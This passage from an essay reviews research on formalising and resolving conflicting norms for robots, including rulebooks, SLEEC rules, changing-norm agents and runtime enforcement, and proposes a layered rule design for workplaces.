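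Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) argue in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* that a specific rule often prevails only because it never conflicted with the general one. In one of their examples, someone must cook on Monday but may not cook vegetables that morning, and can follow both rules by cooking something else. Similarly, a robot that must deliver a part but may not use the corridor can go through the yard. A workplace robot has to merge rules from different people and institutions, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

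### Rulebooks

Engineers have developed more exact ways to rank rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that the self-driving car company nuTonomy used. Each rule in a rulebook scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks that rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible.

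The rulebook also ranks the rules, but it can leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.

Suppose a robot can deliver a part by three routes, and its rulebook has three rules.

| Route | Safety: metres too close to a person | Privacy: seconds spent filming people at prayer | Delay: minutes late |
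|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Loading bay | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Yard | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The vendor's base rulebook ranks safety above privacy and delay but doesn't rank those two against each other. The bay and the yard are both better than the main aisle because they are safer. Neither is better than the other under this ranking, since the bay is worse for privacy and the yard is worse for delay. If a site ranks privacy above delay, its robot uses the yard. A hospital store that sends out blood might rank delay higher, in which case its robot would use the bay.

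Censi and colleagues proved that ranking a previously unranked pair of rules never reverses a preference that the base rulebook already had. The main aisle therefore stays last at both sites, and the vendor doesn't have to test that again. Adding a new rule is riskier, because the old preferences are generally sure to survive only if the new rule goes at the bottom, and local laws usually belong near the top. If a new fire rule at the top barred robots from the bay and the yard, the main aisle would go from worst to best, and the vendor would have to repeat its tests.

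An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows how much the order of rules can matter. They gave a car's planner false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake and slow down before impact. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault than to avoiding those that would be someone else's, the car stayed in its lane and hit at a higher speed. A robot vendor could use a similar ranking to protect itself from lawsuits while putting people near its robots at greater risk. Censi and colleagues concluded that public regulation, rather than engineers, should set priorities on safety and liability.

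Their production code had about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalises 19 driving rules whose priorities can change with the context, and reports that the results agree well with human judgements of driving. It also reports that the best path can depend on how a rule combines violations. If one robot passes a worker once, 0.5 metres too close, and another passes ten times, 0.1 metres too close each time, the first is worse if the rule counts the largest violation, and the second is worse if it counts the total.

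This is good evidence that rulebooks work for driving, where most rules concern position and speed. It is weaker evidence for workplaces, because it is much harder to score how badly a robot has breached a collective agreement.

### Rules with "unless" clauses

Nurses, lawyers and shop stewards can't easily check a list of scoring functions. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a simpler notation, SLEEC, named after the five kinds of norm in the title. Each rule has a trigger, a response, an optional time limit, and "unless" clauses for exceptions. A rule for the idle-time case could read:

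when IdleLogOrdered then StartLog within 10 minutes unless (not councilAgreed) then AskCouncil

Software can then search the rules for conflicts before anyone deploys the robot. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a care robot that must call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the robot finds someone on the floor, it must call within four minutes if the person has agreed to a call, and otherwise must not call for four minutes. Suppose it finds someone who has not agreed, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must now call within three minutes of finding the person, but it is banned from calling for four.

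Their suggested repair shortens the ban to one minute. That removes the conflict, but it also protects a refusal less when there is no fire. An "unless" clause for smoke alarms would be a narrower fix. A different check revealed a worse problem with the same rule. The robot would never have called for help for an unconscious person, who can't agree to a call. Calinescu and colleagues limit the ban to responsive people, so the robot needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive, such as asking if they are all right.

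Some of the tools compare rules in pairs. Others check the whole set, so a designer could use them to catch a conflict among three rules even when any two of them are compatible. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that checks the whole set, with five checks. Two detect conflicts, and the other three detect rules that are redundant, too restrictive, or insufficient to prevent a known harm. The tool's evaluation was a preliminary study with eight stakeholders, so it is too early to say how well a works council and a vendor could use it together.

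The software finds conflicts but doesn't decide which rule should give way. Calinescu and colleagues leave that to negotiation between the people affected. If those people can't agree on a workable set of rules, the developer should cancel the robot, which Calinescu and colleagues regard as a good result.

### Norms that change

Workers also change their minds after a robot arrives. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes SocialBot, a chat agent that updates its rules as people talk to it. It shares information about someone only with that person's permission. A later permission can make an exception to an earlier ban, and a later broad ban cancels earlier permissions. When a permission and a ban partly overlap, the ban applies in the overlap, whichever came first. If a worker told a robot using this method "you may film me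 in the loading bay" and "don't film me praying", it would not film the worker praying in the bay.

SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues. The researchers generated the dialogues to cover every type of conflict in their theory, so the result shows that the program follows the theory, but not how it would handle vague or sarcastic remarks at work. The dialogues also covered only one kind of act, sharing a person's likes and dislikes.

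Two limits matter more for a workplace robot. The method follows one person's norms at a time, so it can't weigh a packer's wishes against a manager's. It also treats "you must" as meaning only "you may". This leaves the agent with no positive duties, so it can always comply by doing nothing and never faces a true conflict, such as a duty to call for help when calling is banned.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

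A robot also needs something to enforce the rules once people have settled them. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, put a separate program between the software that plans and the software that moves the robot. The program can allow each proposed act, modify it (for example by lowering the speed), deny it, or refer it to a human. It then monitors the movement and can stop it. Its rules depend on a site profile, so a deployer can change them without retraining the model.

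Qin and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with a mobile base, using 1,000 trials for each method. The program blocked 96.2% of unauthorised acts, compared with 59.5% for a simple fixed list of rules. Two earlier methods that check acts only beforehand also blocked 96.2%, but they detected no violations after the movement had started, while the program detected 61.3%.

The 61.3% result is weak evidence of how well a real robot would do. The researchers set the probability that the monitor would notice a violation, and their settings averaged 60% across the four site profiles, close to the result. The monitor detected only 24.8% of cases in which people came too close, because it ignored people unless the profile marked the space as shared with humans. If a deployer chose the wrong profile, the robot would ignore a person walking up to it. Proximity checks therefore belong in the safety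 controller, where no profile can switch them off.

The program also assumes that its rules don't contradict each other, so it can enforce a solution to a conflict but can't produce one. Qin and colleagues list engineers and safety officers, but not workers, as the people they expect to write the rules. These people would draw on technical standards and later on the robot's logs.

### A layered design

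These methods can support a design with four layers. The vendor writes a small core of rules that apply everywhere, such as stopping for people, clearing exits, calling for help, and keeping identifiable images no longer than the task requires. A legal layer adds the rules of the country or state. The deployer and the workers agree on site settings for whatever the core and the law leave open. The robot refers any remaining conflicts to a named person. If a conflict is too urgent to ask about, the robot follows a ranking of the rules that the integrator set in advance, as in a rulebook.

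In the recording case, the core requires a safety log without speech. The German legal layer keeps sound storage off, and the site settings might add a push-to-talk button for workers. If engineers can't explain a fault without sound, they ask the deployer and the works council for a limited test. The robot can keep working in the meantime because it doesn't need the sound to move safely.

The layers also handle the idle-time order, but the result varies more by location. In Germany the legal layer blocks the log until the works council agrees. In California the log is probably lawful, so the outcome depends on the site settings. If the workers there haven't agreed to such a log, the robot declines and refers the manager to whoever represents them. A deployer could appoint a representative who approves everything, and California law wouldn't generally prevent that, so a vendor that wants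 to protect those workers has to put a limit in the core.

In the separation case, the core contains a fixed method for calculating a safe distance, and the integrator tests it against local requirements. After the robot reports the repeated stops, the crew and the deployer choose between a slower pass and a different route.

The organiser case depends on what the robot kept. If the core deletes canteen images within seconds and the site settings make the canteen a camera-free zone, the robot will have no canteen footage from last month to hand over when ordered to. If the robot did save video of an accident and a court requests it, the request goes to the deployer's lawyer under the escalation list.

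Each layer needs an author and someone to keep it up to date.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who maintains it | When it needs to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | The vendor, after consulting workers and regulators in the countries where it sells | The vendor, on a published schedule | A new hazard or ability |
| Legal layer | Local lawyers whom the vendor pays, ideally with a regulator's review | The same lawyers, with the deployer adding collective agreements | A new statute, judgment or agreement |
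| Site settings | The deployer and the workers' representatives | Both, with the integrator testing any change to movement | A new task, layout or crew |
| Escalation list | The deployer and the workers' representatives | The deployer | A named person leaves or changes jobs |

The legal layer would be the most expensive. If a vendor sold robots in 30 countries and each changed a relevant rule four times a year, its lawyers would have 120 changes to make, or about one every three days. Many of the changed rules would rank near the top of the robot's priorities, where a new rule can reverse choices that the vendor has already tested. Regulators could reduce the work by publishing their rules in a form that software can read, but the lawyers would still have to interpret words such as "proportionate". A small vendor might sell in fewer countries to avoid some of this work.

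The strongest objection to the layered design is that a law may require what the core forbids. Suppose a government that bans independent unions orders every robot to keep its canteen footage for a year. The vendor could change the core for that country, but other governments would then know they could demand the same. It could leave the core alone and expose the site manager to prosecution. Or it could stop selling there, and the deployer might buy a robot from a company with no such core. The vendor can't make this choice by following a maxim or rulebook, and the workers most affected have little influence over it. A vendor can decide before it enters the country, publish the decision, and tell deployers and workers what its robots will do if they receive such an order.
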